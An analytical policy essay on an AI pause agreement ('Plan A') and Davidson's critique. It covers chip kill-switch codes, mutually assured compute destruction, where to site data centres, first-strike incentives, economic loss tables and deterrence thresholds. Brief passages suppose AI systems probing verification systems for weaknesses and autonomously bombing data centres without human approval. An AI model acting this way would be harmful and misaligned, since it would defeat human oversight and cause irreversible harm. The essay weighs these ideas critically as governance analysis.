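Davidson is unsure whether a hardware limit or Plan A is safer, and suspects that Kokotajlo's team is too. The choice depends largely on whether a designer worries more about withdrawal or cheating. A hardware limit slows an open race but gives covert projects better algorithms to copy, while Plan A does the reverse. The case for limiting hardware would be stronger if inspectors turned out to be good at finding hidden chips.

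In Gan's main example, verified safety research by both sides extends the agreement from 19 months to 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to nearly 32. Slower growth in compute would also help in his model. Plan A's full pause is supposed to last five years, from 2035 to 2040. Under Plan A, compute would by then be growing only about a third as fast as Gan assumes, which might stretch his 19 months to nearly five years.

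An agreement could also let compute grow up to a ceiling based on the notice period. With the fivefold figure, compute could rise to about seven times its 2030 level before a race took less than three months. The ceiling would be four times the 2030 level if a were 1, and about 16 times if a were 0.5. Plan A would pass the sevenfold level after about 15 months. A sevenfold ceiling would still give developers much of the extra compute that Kokotajlo wants for safer but less efficient methods.

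## Designing mutual destruction and limiting the risk of war

Plan A would let compute grow far past such a ceiling. To make the growth reversible, it would give each state the means to destroy the data centres the other has built since signing. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this destruction could come about in several ways. A state might openly start an intelligence explosion and ignore every protest, or it might stop letting others see what its data centres were doing. The two sides might also fall out over something unrelated to AI, such as a war over Taiwan.

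### How each state could destroy the other's compute

Kokotajlo recommends using two methods together, although he thinks either might be enough.

The first is a code that a chip needs to keep working. China and the United States would each send codes to the other's chips. If either side stopped sending them, the other's chips would stop working. The idea is older than Plan A. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should need a valid licence to run.

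*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes one possible design, in which thousands of small circuits scattered through each chip would each block essential calculations unless they had recently received authorisation. The chips would stop when authorisation lapses because an "off" signal can't reliably reach chips that are shielded, disconnected from the internet and in an unknown location.

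Each code would have to expire within an hour or so. If a code lasted a day, the chips could run for up to a day after the rival stopped sending codes, and with the fivefold figure a race in 2040 would take only about 14 hours. But if codes expired that quickly, an hour-long communications failure could stop every data centre that a country had built since signing.

Withholding a code leaves the chips intact, so if the alarm turns out to be false, the rival can resume sending codes and both sides lose little. But if the violation is real, a state with millions of idle chips has a strong reason to try to bypass the lock, so the threat must also include a way to destroy the chips.

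The second method is to put the new data centres where the rival can reach them. In Plan A's example, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada. If the deal collapsed, China could seize the American sites and the United States could seize the Chinese ones. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy their own chips rather than let an enemy have them, so neither country would end up with the compute.

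The two methods work badly together if the staff do not act in time, because China would hold both the American chips and the codes that make them run. In 2040, this would raise China's share of the world's compute from 20% to 55%, according to the figures Davidson takes from Plan A. An agreement could prevent this by making each chip require codes from both its owner and the rival.

Some compute stays outside the threat. Davidson's Forethought post explains that each country keeps chips equal to its pre-deal stock in "cold storage", so a collapse would return both sides roughly to where they started. The threat does cover new chip factories and robots, because a state that kept them could soon replace its lost data centres. Plan A confines them to special zones within the rival's reach.

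### Why destruction should be costly but bloodless

A state that destroys its rival's compute must expect the rival to respond in kind. Kokotajlo wants the resulting loss to be large so that governments use the threat only as a last resort. He also wants to keep the damage away from people. Many American data centres are in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, and he thinks Chinese missile strikes there could easily start a world war, even if China aimed only at the chips. He hopes that losing chips in a third country would give the two governments "an off-ramp from World War III rather than an on-ramp", but he accepts that it could still lead to war.

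Planning for the mutual destruction of data centres conflicts with limiting the risk of war as the economy comes to depend on AI. The more a country relies on its new data centres, the more destroying them resembles an attack on the whole country, even if they are thousands of kilometres away and nobody in them dies.

### Sabotage without an agreement

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose, uses the same weakness but does not need a treaty.

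| | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Mutually assured compute destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | None needed | A signed deal with inspection |
| What sets it off | A rival's bid for dominance | The collapse of the deal |
| Method | Covert interference, cyberattacks or physical strikes | Withholding codes, then seizing or destroying sites |
| Location of the targets | Wherever the rival chose to build | Places both sides chose because they are easy to attack |
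| What the target keeps | Whatever the attack misses | Its pre-deal stock of chips |

Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend some steps that would bring the two ideas closer, such as building data centres far from cities. Commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, Hendrycks complained that Plan A gave deterrence its own section without mentioning his earlier proposal, although he had pointed out the omission before publication. He said it would count as plagiarism in any other context. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz also calls compute destruction a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Plan A does resemble that proposal, but it adds the codes, the foreign sites and the protected stock, which all depend on a deal.

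The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, summarises objections to sabotage from critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Like Arnold, they doubt that governments can see a rival's progress well enough. They add that nobody knows which acts would provoke an attack, that an attack could escalate, and that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is poor. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas a state relying on sabotage would have to attack first, based on its own reading of a rival's research.

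Sabotage may also achieve less than its supporters hope. One researcher modelled how long strikes on American and Chinese AI compute would delay superintelligence. In the model, destroying 50 to 90% of a country's present compute caused little delay, because on current trends each year adds more compute than the last. Destroying chip factories caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but this worked best before the country had installed most of the chips it needed.

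In the same model, a government could offset much of the damage by giving nine-tenths of its surviving compute to its leading developer. No attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years, and a serious attempt would need to hit several dozen targets. The exact delays depend on uncertain forecasts of chip production and software progress, but under any forecast, a state that can rebuild its data centres will eventually get back to where it was.

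Compute destruction would face the same limit. The delay could be longer because Plan A makes the targets easier to reach and includes the factories among them, but both states would keep their engineers, algorithms and old chips. The destruction would give them time to negotiate a new deal, and the race would resume if they failed.

Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction reply that the threat of sabotage already exists, whether or not anyone approves of it, and that governments can use it as a basis for cooperation and verification. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* adds that states can deter each other but cannot reliably deter groups such as terrorists, so powerful states share an interest in knowing where advanced chips are. The existing threat is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, but it does not show that sabotage would keep the peace. The shared interest in tracking chips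 strengthens the case for a compute agreement, which also depends on tracking them.

### What attacks on data centres have done so far

On 1 March 2026, early in the Iran war, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged by a strike near it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted them. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory body cited in the article, called this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company.

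The attack disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Six months later, Amazon said it could not restore data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

Russia and Ukraine then began attacking each other's data centres. A Russian attack on Kyiv on 25 September killed at least three people and injured seven. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) says the attacks on data centres disrupted internet access for 100,000 households.

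In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex within about a week. On 14 October they struck Russia's largest data centre, which belongs to Sberbank, the country's biggest bank. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* reports that Ukraine described its attacks as a response to Russian ones. The sites hit that month held about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity. Most services came back within weeks, but full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

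What had happened to the AI chips was much less clear. The Yandex sites housed all three of the company's supercomputers. Specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) thought fire and smoke had probably damaged them seriously, and that replacing the Nvidia chips could take years. Yandex later said that all three were undamaged and that it had moved them elsewhere (Meduza, *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site*, 2026).

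Yandex had an obvious reason to play down its losses, but an attacker would have trouble proving it wrong. A strike can burn a building but leave the chips usable, or destroy the chips and still let the owner claim that they work. This is a serious problem for Plan A, because a state that doubted its strike had worked might attack again, and a state that had lost its chips might not be believed. An agreement could require both sides to let inspectors count the destroyed chips, but a state might not want to admit them so soon after an attack.

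All these attacks happened in wars that had already begun, and none was between two nuclear powers. They show that armed forces will target data centres and that the damage can last for months. They provide little evidence on whether destroying American chips in Mongolia would start a war between the United States and China.

### Whether destruction could come in time

Davidson worries that detecting a violation could take days and destroying the compute could take days more. The next table uses the race lengths from his figures (about 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040), assuming steady progress.

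| Time from the start of the race to destruction | Share of the race completed in 2033 | Share completed in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.3% | 7% |
| 6 hours | 2% | 43% |
| 1 day | 7% | All of it |
| 3 days | 21% | All of it |

The violator also keeps what it learned before the data centres were destroyed. Davidson expects it to keep copying its AI models and new algorithms to safety during the race. Three days of racing in 2033 would produce as much progress as 75 days at the 2030 speed. If both states then had only equal stocks of old chips left, the violator would need about 290 more days to finish and its rival a full year. In 2040, six hours of racing would give the violator a lead of about five months.

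Kokotajlo proposes speeding up detection by publishing the activity logs of research data centres as they are produced. With monthly audits, a company would have weeks to race between visits, and a few officials might not recognise a dangerous experiment. Live logs would let rival companies and foreign governments look for dangerous experiments at the same time, which should make detection much faster as long as the logs are accurate.

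Davidson doubts that a verification system would stay reliable against a state determined to deceive it, particularly if that state could set millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses. He proposes safeguards on AI systems everywhere to stop them from helping with such a search. He admits this is tricky, because the people strengthening the system need to look for the same weaknesses.

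He also suggests handing the final decision to highly reliable AI systems as the compute overhang grows. They would bomb the data centres when they detected a violation, without waiting for a president to agree. This would avoid days of hesitation but remove the chance to notice a mistake. If each side had such a system, and each wrongly detected a violation once a century on average, there would be about an 18% chance of at least one mistaken attack in ten years. Automating the decision would also be hard to reconcile with the understanding that Bessent described in November 2026, under which humans would always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

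It would be safer to automate only the codes, so that an alarm could stop the suspected chips within an hour while the two governments still decided whether to destroy anything. A mistake would then mean some lost hours of computing, for which the agreement could provide compensation. This would fail if the violator had disabled the lock, a possibility Davidson also raises.

Inspectors could test for disabled locks by withholding codes from a random sample of chips and checking that those chips stopped. If somebody had disabled the lock on 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The test would miss a bypass that a state was holding back until the race began.

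### Defended sites and the reward for striking first

A violator could also protect its data centres from seizure. Davidson imagines a state disrupting its rival's armed forces and flying in troops to hold the sites, even if only for the few days it needs. He proposes banning the owner's forces from the area around its data centres and from anywhere near the host country.

Mongolia suits this purpose because its only neighbours are China and Russia, so American troops would have to cross the airspace of one of them to get there. Chinese troops would have to cross an ocean to reach Canada. But negotiators would have to decide what "near" means. The United States has bases in South Korea, about 2,000 kilometres from the Mongolian capital, and would not close them for a compute agreement.

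Air defences and reinforced buildings would cause the same problem more slowly. After the October attacks, Russian officials began talks with the military about protecting data centres, and some commentators attributed Sberbank's lack of disruption to better protection. Under a compute agreement, such precautions would weaken the threat that enforces the deal. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles for a similar reason, so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other. A compute agreement would need to limit the defences of data centres in the same way, while still allowing enough security to keep out terrorists and thieves.

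Vulnerable sites also create a danger that a state might destroy its rival's compute and prevent the rival from responding. The table shows what this would be worth in 2040. It uses Davidson's shares of world compute and assumes that the world has 10,000 times as much compute as in 2030 and that each side's pre-deal stock survives in storage.

| What happens to the new data centres | Which side has more compute afterwards |
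|---|---|
| Both sides keep theirs | The United States, by 1.75 to 1 |
| Both sides lose theirs | The United States, by 10 to 1 |
| Only China loses them | The United States, by about 44,000 to 1 |
| Only the United States loses them | China, by about 2,500 to 1 |

A successful first strike would benefit a state far more than anything else it could do, and each government would know that the other saw this too. In a crisis over Taiwan, either might attack the other's data centres for fear of losing its own first, even if both had followed every rule about AI. Nuclear powers reduced this danger by putting missiles on submarines, which an enemy cannot find and destroy all at once.

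Codes can serve the same purpose. If the United States seized the Chinese data centres in Canada, China could still stop the American chips by withholding codes. Destroying the equipment that sends the codes would not help the attacker, because its own chips would still stop. It would have to steal the means of producing the codes or disable the locks in advance. Codes therefore make a first strike less attractive, whereas with foreign sites alone the result would depend on which army moved faster. This is a strong reason to use both methods, and to delay any large build-up of compute until the codes have passed years of testing.

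### Armed forces that run on the same chips

Armed forces increasingly use commercial data centres. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the American military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud and did not disclose whether the March attacks affected its operations.

If an army relied on AI to find targets, move supplies or defend its networks, losing its data centres would weaken it when relations with its rival were at their worst. Its government could not easily tell whether the rival was enforcing a compute agreement or preparing to invade. A nuclear power that feared an invasion might put its weapons on alert, so destroying the data centres could raise the risk of nuclear war even if it killed no one.

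An agreement could reduce the risk of war by keeping essential military systems off the threatened chips. Each state could run these systems on part of the protected stock of chips it held before the deal, and inspectors could count those chips without seeing what they compute. The exemption would have to be small, since a state could also use the chips for a covert project. Above all, nuclear warning and command systems should not depend on any data centre that the rival is entitled to destroy.

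### Attacks that spread to other targets

Davidson concludes that carrying out the threat would in practice destroy most of the physical economy, because the threat also has to cover chip factories and robots. That would look much more like total war than a limited act of enforcement.

The war between Russia and Ukraine shows how the range of targets can grow. Both countries have also attacked each other's refineries, power stations and ports. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center* reports that Ukrainian drones hit technology companies first, then a Sberbank data centre, and also a finance ministry site that reportedly holds tax records. The Sberbank data centre is close to the Balakovo nuclear power plant, which supplies its electricity. Nobody reported damage to the plant, but a stray drone hitting it could have caused a far worse disaster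 than the loss of a supercomputer.

The parties to a compute agreement can choose data centre sites before construction begins. They could keep data centres away from towns, nuclear plants and dams, give them dedicated power supplies, and store ordinary records such as bank accounts and tax files elsewhere. The agreement could also list every building that a state may destroy if the deal collapses, and require enough warning for staff to leave. But in 2040, a violator could complete 7% of the race during even an hour's warning. Stopping the chips by code first would give staff time to leave without giving the violator more computing time.

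### Host countries and a third major power

Friedman objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with their own interests. He adds that making data centres vulnerable does not necessarily make the situation stable. Another critic, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, could not imagine Canadian voters allowing China to build thousands of data centres, especially if the sites were chosen because the United States could easily attack them. Mowshowitz does not think this is an especially hard part of the plan if the host country makes enough money from it.

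Kokotajlo is not committed to either country and expects others to volunteer. Mongolia, for instance, has almost no AI industry and could ask in return for part-ownership of the data centres or the right to see inside them. But hosts would also risk being attacked. Iranian drones hit American-owned data centres in two Gulf states, although both states also host American forces and might have been attacked anyway.

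Electricity is a more basic obstacle. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that Mongolia's grid has a capacity of only about 2 gigawatts. At the H100's efficiency, the whole grid could power about 2 million H100-equivalents, or 1% of the 200 million that Plan A forecasts worldwide at the start of 2029. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but the United States would still have to build an enormous number of power stations in Mongolia before the data centres could open.

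A host country near the rival is also likely to depend on it. Mongolia sells most of its exports to China, so China could press Mongolia to cut off power to American data centres without formally destroying anything. The United States could put similar pressure on Canada. An agreement should treat such interference by a host as an act by the state that pressed for it. Otherwise, each side will have a quiet way to use the threat in disputes over tariffs.

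The arrangement becomes more complicated if a third power catches up, such as Europe in Davidson's example. Europe would presumably put some data centres within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. The United States could then no longer destroy all of Europe's compute by itself, and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe might also start an intelligence explosion together that the United States could not stop. The concern is plausible because, by Davidson's figures, countries other than the United States and China would hold 45% of the world's compute in 2040.

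Codes would help here too. If every European chip needed codes from both Washington and Beijing, either government could stop the chips without the other's consent. If the same rule applied to all three powers, no two could race against the third. But each additional member able to stop the others' chips adds another way for the system to shut down by mistake. With automatic alarms as reliable as those in the earlier example, three powers would face a 26% chance of at least one false shutdown in ten years, compared with 18% for two. That risk might be tolerable if the chips could be restarted the next day, but not if a false alarm also sent bombers.

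## Pricing the economic loss and judging whether a state would accept it

A state's willingness to destroy its rival's data centres depends on how much it would lose when the rival responded in kind. When 80,000 Hours pressed Kokotajlo for a figure, he gave none, but said the loss would be significant at first and would grow as the economy came to depend on AI.

We can roughly estimate the loss by using figures from late 2026 and supposing that somebody destroyed half of the AI compute in the United States today. Plan A's threat would cover only compute built after signing, but with compute growing fivefold a year, that would be half of the total after about five months, 80% after one year and 99% after three.

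### The cost of replacing chips and buildings

Most American AI compute belongs to a few large companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year. Fitzgerald's figures imply that they have spent about $1.2 trillion since the start of 2024, if the other quarters of 2025 resembled the third.

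That sum can stand in for the value of all AI compute in the United States. These four companies and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States. The $1.2 trillion includes some spending on warehouses and foreign sites, but it leaves out spending by smaller cloud companies and by AI developers that own their chips.

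Counting chips gives a similar answer. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At Scher and colleagues' price of about $31,000 each, the American 72% would have cost roughly $340 billion. The world's stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, and another tripling in 2026 would bring the American figure to about $1 trillion. The $1 trillion figure is probably too high, because newer chips cost less for the same work.

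Google says that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres. If all $1.2 trillion divides the same way, replacing half of the chips would cost $390 billion and replacing half of the buildings another $210 billion. A sudden rush to rebuild could push these figures up. The economist Dean Baker (2026) points out in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that computer prices were already rising at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter.

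### Lost output, falling shares and bad loans

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, partly because of the AI buildout and spending on software (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Investment in computers and related equipment rose at a rate of 37.4% in the government's first estimate (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Baker attributes the growth in investment almost entirely to AI.

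These figures measure what companies spend on building AI, not what the economy would lose without it. The United States imports many of the chips, and Rainey notes that these imports held growth back. Rebuilding after an attack could raise GDP even though the country would be poorer.

Forecasts of how much AI will add to output vary widely. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists estimates of 0.15 percentage points of growth a year from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, 0.2 from the IMF, 0.4 to 1.3 from the OECD and about 30 from Epoch AI. After three years, between 0.5% and 4% of output would depend on AI under the first three forecasts, and more than half under Epoch AI's. The estimate here assumes that 1% of output depends on AI, or about $320 billion a year in a roughly $32 trillion economy, and that destroying half of the compute would remove half of that output. Firms would reduce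 the loss by keeping their most valuable uses of AI running, but a sudden failure could also disrupt businesses that barely use AI, as the attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centres did.

A fall in share prices would partly reflect the same lost chips and profits, so adding the whole fall to the estimate would count them twice. It would also make households spend less. Baker thinks stock market gains are behind the recent growth in consumption, and warns that the economy is vulnerable to a collapse in AI. If American shares lost $10 trillion in value and households cut their spending by three cents for every dollar lost, spending would fall by $300 billion a year.

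The effect on credit is harder to price. The four companies had only $62 billion of free cash flow in the past year, by Fitzgerald's count, so they would have to borrow most of the money to rebuild. Lenders might already be facing heavy losses. SemiAnalysis' *How to price a GPU loan* forecasts AI investment of about $11.1 trillion between 2024 and 2029, with credit markets as the main source of funds. Nvidia and six financial institutions have set up platforms meant to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors, according to Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026). If the chips securing such loans were destroyed, lenders, insurers and borrowers would dispute who had to pay, and new lending could stop when companies most needed it.

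The next table adds up the losses, excluding any from a credit crisis. It assumes that output and spending recover steadily during rebuilding, so the total loss in each is half its initial yearly loss multiplied by the number of years rebuilding takes.

| Cost in billions of dollars | Half of the chips, replaced in one year | Half of the chips and buildings, replaced in three years | The same, if 10% of output depended on AI |
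|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 390 | 600 | 600 |
| Lost output | 80 | 240 | 2,400 |
| Lower household spending | 150 | 450 | 450 |
| Total | 620 | 1,290 | 3,450 |
| Total as a share of one year's GDP | 2% | 4% | 11% |

Replacing the destroyed data centres is the largest cost today and the best measured. Once a tenth of output depends on AI, lost output costs four times as much as replacement, so any estimate for a later year is based mainly on a guess about how much output will depend on AI.

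### Comparison with a chip disruption in Taiwan

In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a blockade of Taiwan would cut American GDP by 3.3% and Chinese GDP by 8.9% in the first year, and that a war would cut them by 6.7% and 16.7%. GDP does not subtract the value of destroyed equipment, so a fair comparison leaves out replacement costs. Under the assumptions in the table, losing half of the chips and buildings would cut American GDP by about 1.2% in the first year, or by 4.9% if a tenth of output depended on AI.

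Destroying half of American AI compute today would therefore probably do less damage than a blockade of Taiwan. A blockade would also stop the supply of chips for cars, phones and machinery, and Bloomberg's figures include lost trade and financial shocks. If the economy depended more on AI, the damage would fall between Bloomberg's estimates for a blockade and for a war.

Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply, about the same ratio as in Bloomberg's blockade scenario. This ratio is of little use in judging which country would lose more if data centres were destroyed, because supply disruptions hurt countries that put ordinary chips into the goods they make. Destroying compute would do more harm to the country that runs more of its economy on AI.

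### Why the loss grows under Plan A

Plan A would make the economy depend on AI very quickly. Astral Codex Ten describes double-digit and even triple-digit annual growth, and the plan caps growth at one doubling a year. After three years of doubling annually, a collapse to the economy's original size would wipe out seven-eighths of output. After five years, it would wipe out 97%.

Households would feel the loss directly. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and the government supports everybody with a citizens' dividend tied to the supply of compute. The dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. If it fell in proportion to compute, destroying 99% of the compute in 2035 would cut it to $16,000. That money would also buy less than it did in 2033 if the robots that made goods cheap were gone.

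How long the damage lasted would depend largely on whether the robots and chip factories survived. If the factories survived and kept tripling the world's compute every year, as in 2025, they could make enough chips to replace half of the American stock in under five months, and 99% of it in under eight. Destroying only the data centres would therefore cause a fairly small economic loss but barely delay a race. For this reason, Davidson expects in a Forethought post that carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy, including factories and robots.

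### Which country would lose more

The next table sets out the 2040 shares that Davidson takes from Plan A, before destruction and with only the stored chips left.

| | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world compute before destruction | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Share afterwards | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Compute for every 100 American units before destruction | 100 | 57 | 129 |
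| Compute for every 100 American units afterwards | 100 | 10 | 15 |

The United States would lose more chips than China, but China would fall further behind, from just over half of the American level to a tenth of it. Other countries would lose the most compute, perhaps without having broken any rule, so they would have good reason to urge both powers to hold back.

Economic damage, however, could be worse for the United States. With today's populations, it would have about seven times as much compute per person as China in 2040, so American households would probably depend on compute more. This strengthens the worry in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the less dependent country might trigger the destruction on purpose.

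If the two economies were the same size, and destroying the data centres cut American output by 60% and Chinese output by 30%, both countries would be much poorer, but China's economy would be 75% larger than America's. A Chinese government that cared mainly about relative power might accept that, unless it thought the American lead in surviving chips mattered more.

The American lead might not last. If China's compute then grew tenfold a year and America's threefold, China would catch up in about two years. Davidson thinks China could well end up dominant after a collapse, because it would have a stronger industrial base and the technology it gained under the deal. He considers this a serious drawback of Plan A but not a decisive one, because he expects the plan's reduction in the danger of an AI takeover to outweigh it.

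### Why fear of retaliation could protect the violator

In nuclear deterrence, fear of Russian retaliation keeps the United States from attacking Russia. Davidson argues that mutual compute destruction reverses this logic. One state breaks the deal by starting an intelligence explosion in its own data centres, and the other has to decide whether to attack first. Fear of retaliation therefore discourages the state that is supposed to enforce the agreement.

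In Davidson's example, the United States breaks the deal. If China responds by destroying the American data centres, it loses its own as well, whereas if it races, both countries keep theirs. The loss from destruction would be certain and immediate, while the danger from the American project would still be open to dispute. Destruction might not even help China win the race that followed, because the Americans could have copied their best models and algorithms to safety.

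A state relying on the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could at least hope to act secretly and keep its own data centres. But under Plan A, it would have placed those data centres within its rival's reach.

The American threat to punish a violation is easier to believe than the Chinese one, because carrying out either threat would widen the American lead in compute. Negotiators could reduce this imbalance by letting China protect a larger stock of chips, but the United States would then give up some of the lead that made the deal acceptable.

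Davidson also doubts that the political will would last, because presidents change and support for a pause may fade. He points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against destroying most of the economy.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo wants the cost to be high and expects a government to pay it if a rival's project is frightening enough. But he accepts that the threat could fail. In an example he gave to 80,000 Hours, a new president favours AI, and researchers have made real progress on safety. American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely and start an intelligence explosion. Other governments have doubts but think things will probably be fine, so they do not want to wreck their economies. The United States assumes they won't carry out the threat and goes ahead.

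Kokotajlo still considers this much better than today's race. Governments would have had several years to study the technology, and outside experts could have criticised the companies' arguments for safety. If other countries had thought the risk was very high, or expected the United States to conquer them, they would have destroyed the compute.

His last step is the weakest. A government that fails to act may have judged the danger smaller than the cost, but if acting would cost it most of its economy, the danger could still be very large. It may also have failed to act because its leaders disagreed, responded to lobbying or ran out of time.

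### When destruction would be worth it

A decision table that measures every loss in years of a country's output makes the disagreement easier to test. If destroying the data centres removed 90% of output and the economy recovered steadily over five years, the loss would be 0.9 × 5/2, or 2.25 years. The example also assumes that a disaster, such as losing control of AI or being conquered, would cause a loss of 30 years of output, and that destroying the data centres would prevent it 90% of the time.

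| Choice | Loss if the rival's project would have ended well | Loss if it would have ended in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the data centres | 2.25 years | 5.25 years |
| Do nothing | 0 | 30 years |

The 5.25 years include the cost of destruction and a remaining 10% chance of the disaster. In general, if destruction costs L, a disaster costs H, and destruction works with probability e, a state should act when the probability of disaster is above

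L / (e × H)

Here that is 2.25/27, or about 8%. This probability is the chance that the violation is real multiplied by the chance that a real one would end in disaster. If inspectors were 50% sure of a violation, the government would have to expect at least a 17% chance of disaster from a real one.

The violator makes its own calculation. If a successful project is worth G to it, the threat deters it only when the chance of punishment is above

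G / (e × G + L)

The next table sets G at 10 years of output. Its first two rows use the totals from the earlier estimate for the United States.

| Cost of destruction to each state | Probability of disaster at which the other state should act | Chance of punishment needed to deter the violator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 years (half of American compute today) | 0.15% | Even certain punishment is not enough |
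| 0.11 years (the same, with 10% of output dependent on AI) | 0.4% | Even certain punishment is not enough |
| 2.25 years (90% of output, recovering over five years) | 8% | 89% |
| 4.5 years (90% of output, recovering over ten years) | 17% | 74% |

If destroying the data centres would cost little, a state can easily justify it, but the threat will not deter a violator that expects an enormous gain. A higher cost makes the threat a stronger deterrent, but only if the violator believes that the other state will carry it out. Kokotajlo and Davidson each describe one side of this trade-off, which exists at every level of cost.

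The chance that destruction works matters at least as much as its cost. If that chance fell from 90% to 50%, perhaps because the violator had already copied its results, the other state would act only if the chance of disaster were at least 15% in the third row and 30% in the fourth. Even certain punishment would no longer deter the violator in either row. Responding quickly therefore strengthens the threat more than increasing the harm it would do.

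The figures also show how much relative position could matter. If each country valued the change in its share of compute at one year of output, then in the third row China would punish the United States only once the chance of disaster reached 12%, while the United States would punish China at 5%.

Real governments could set much higher thresholds than these, because a president would be asking voters to accept poverty immediately to avoid something that might never happen. The figure of 30 years for a disaster is also only an assumption. A government that thought it could live with a rival's superintelligence would use a much smaller figure. At five years, the threshold in the third row would be a 50% chance of disaster.

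### Whether a failed bluff is better than today's race

Kokotajlo's comparison with the present depends on how dangerous someone thinks the present is. He believes that losing control of AI is more likely than not under race conditions. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 60% in today's race, 10% under a deal that holds, and 90% after a failed bluff, because the compute overhang makes the intelligence explosion so fast. The deal is then safer than racing if the bluff has less than about a 62% chance of failing.

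Someone more optimistic about the race could reach the opposite conclusion. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% for today's race, 5% for a deal that holds and 50% for a failed bluff, the deal is safer only if the bluff fails less than 11% of the time. Kokotajlo's team estimates a chance of around 50% that the deal will have collapsed or seriously weakened by 2040. Not every such collapse would include a failed bluff, but if about one in four did, the deal would be worse than racing on the optimist's figures.

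Kokotajlo would dispute the figures for a failed bluff, because in his example researchers have made progress on safety and governments have reason to think the risk is low. That progress would have to outweigh the danger of an intelligence explosion that takes hours or days instead of a year. His concern about such a fast explosion also makes him open to Davidson's proposal to limit hardware instead.

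### The missing warning signal

The threat also lacks the clear warning that radar gives of a nuclear attack. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that deterrence would be much weaker if the only evidence of a missile launch were a consensus among experts who often disagree, and that AI is in this position.

The problem affects the violator's expectations as well as the other state's decision. In the third row of the table, the violator has to believe there is at least an 89% chance of punishment. It is unlikely to believe this if it expects foreign experts to argue for weeks about whether its experiment was dangerous. The critic adds that leaders who see this will expect governments to use the threat less often against dangerous AI and more often for unrelated reasons, which makes signing less attractive.

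The live public logs that Kokotajlo proposes should help people notice an experiment quickly, but they do not establish how dangerous it is. He says his team's biggest concern is mistaken approval by regulators.

An agreement could avoid some disputes by punishing acts that anyone can recognise, such as cutting off the logs, expelling inspectors or blocking access to a data centre. These are much easier to establish than a dangerous advance in AI. A violator could still run its experiment openly and insist that it was safe, but it could no longer hide the experiment and then dispute what had happened.

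### Letting machines carry out the threat

Davidson proposes letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres, so that a government could not lose its nerve and back out. A violator would no longer have to guess whether a president was willing to ruin the economy. This works only if the president cannot switch the system off at the last minute, which also means that nobody could stop a mistaken strike.

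Suppose, as before, that each side's system makes one mistake a century on average, and that both countries lose 2.25 years of output in each mistaken attack. With two systems, the expected annual loss is 2% of 2.25 years of output, or 4.5% of a year's output. If an unpunished breakout had a 50% chance of causing the 30-year disaster, automation would be worthwhile if it prevented at least one breakout about every 330 years. If one mistaken attack in ten also started a war that destroyed 30 years of output, automation would have to prevent one about every 140 years.

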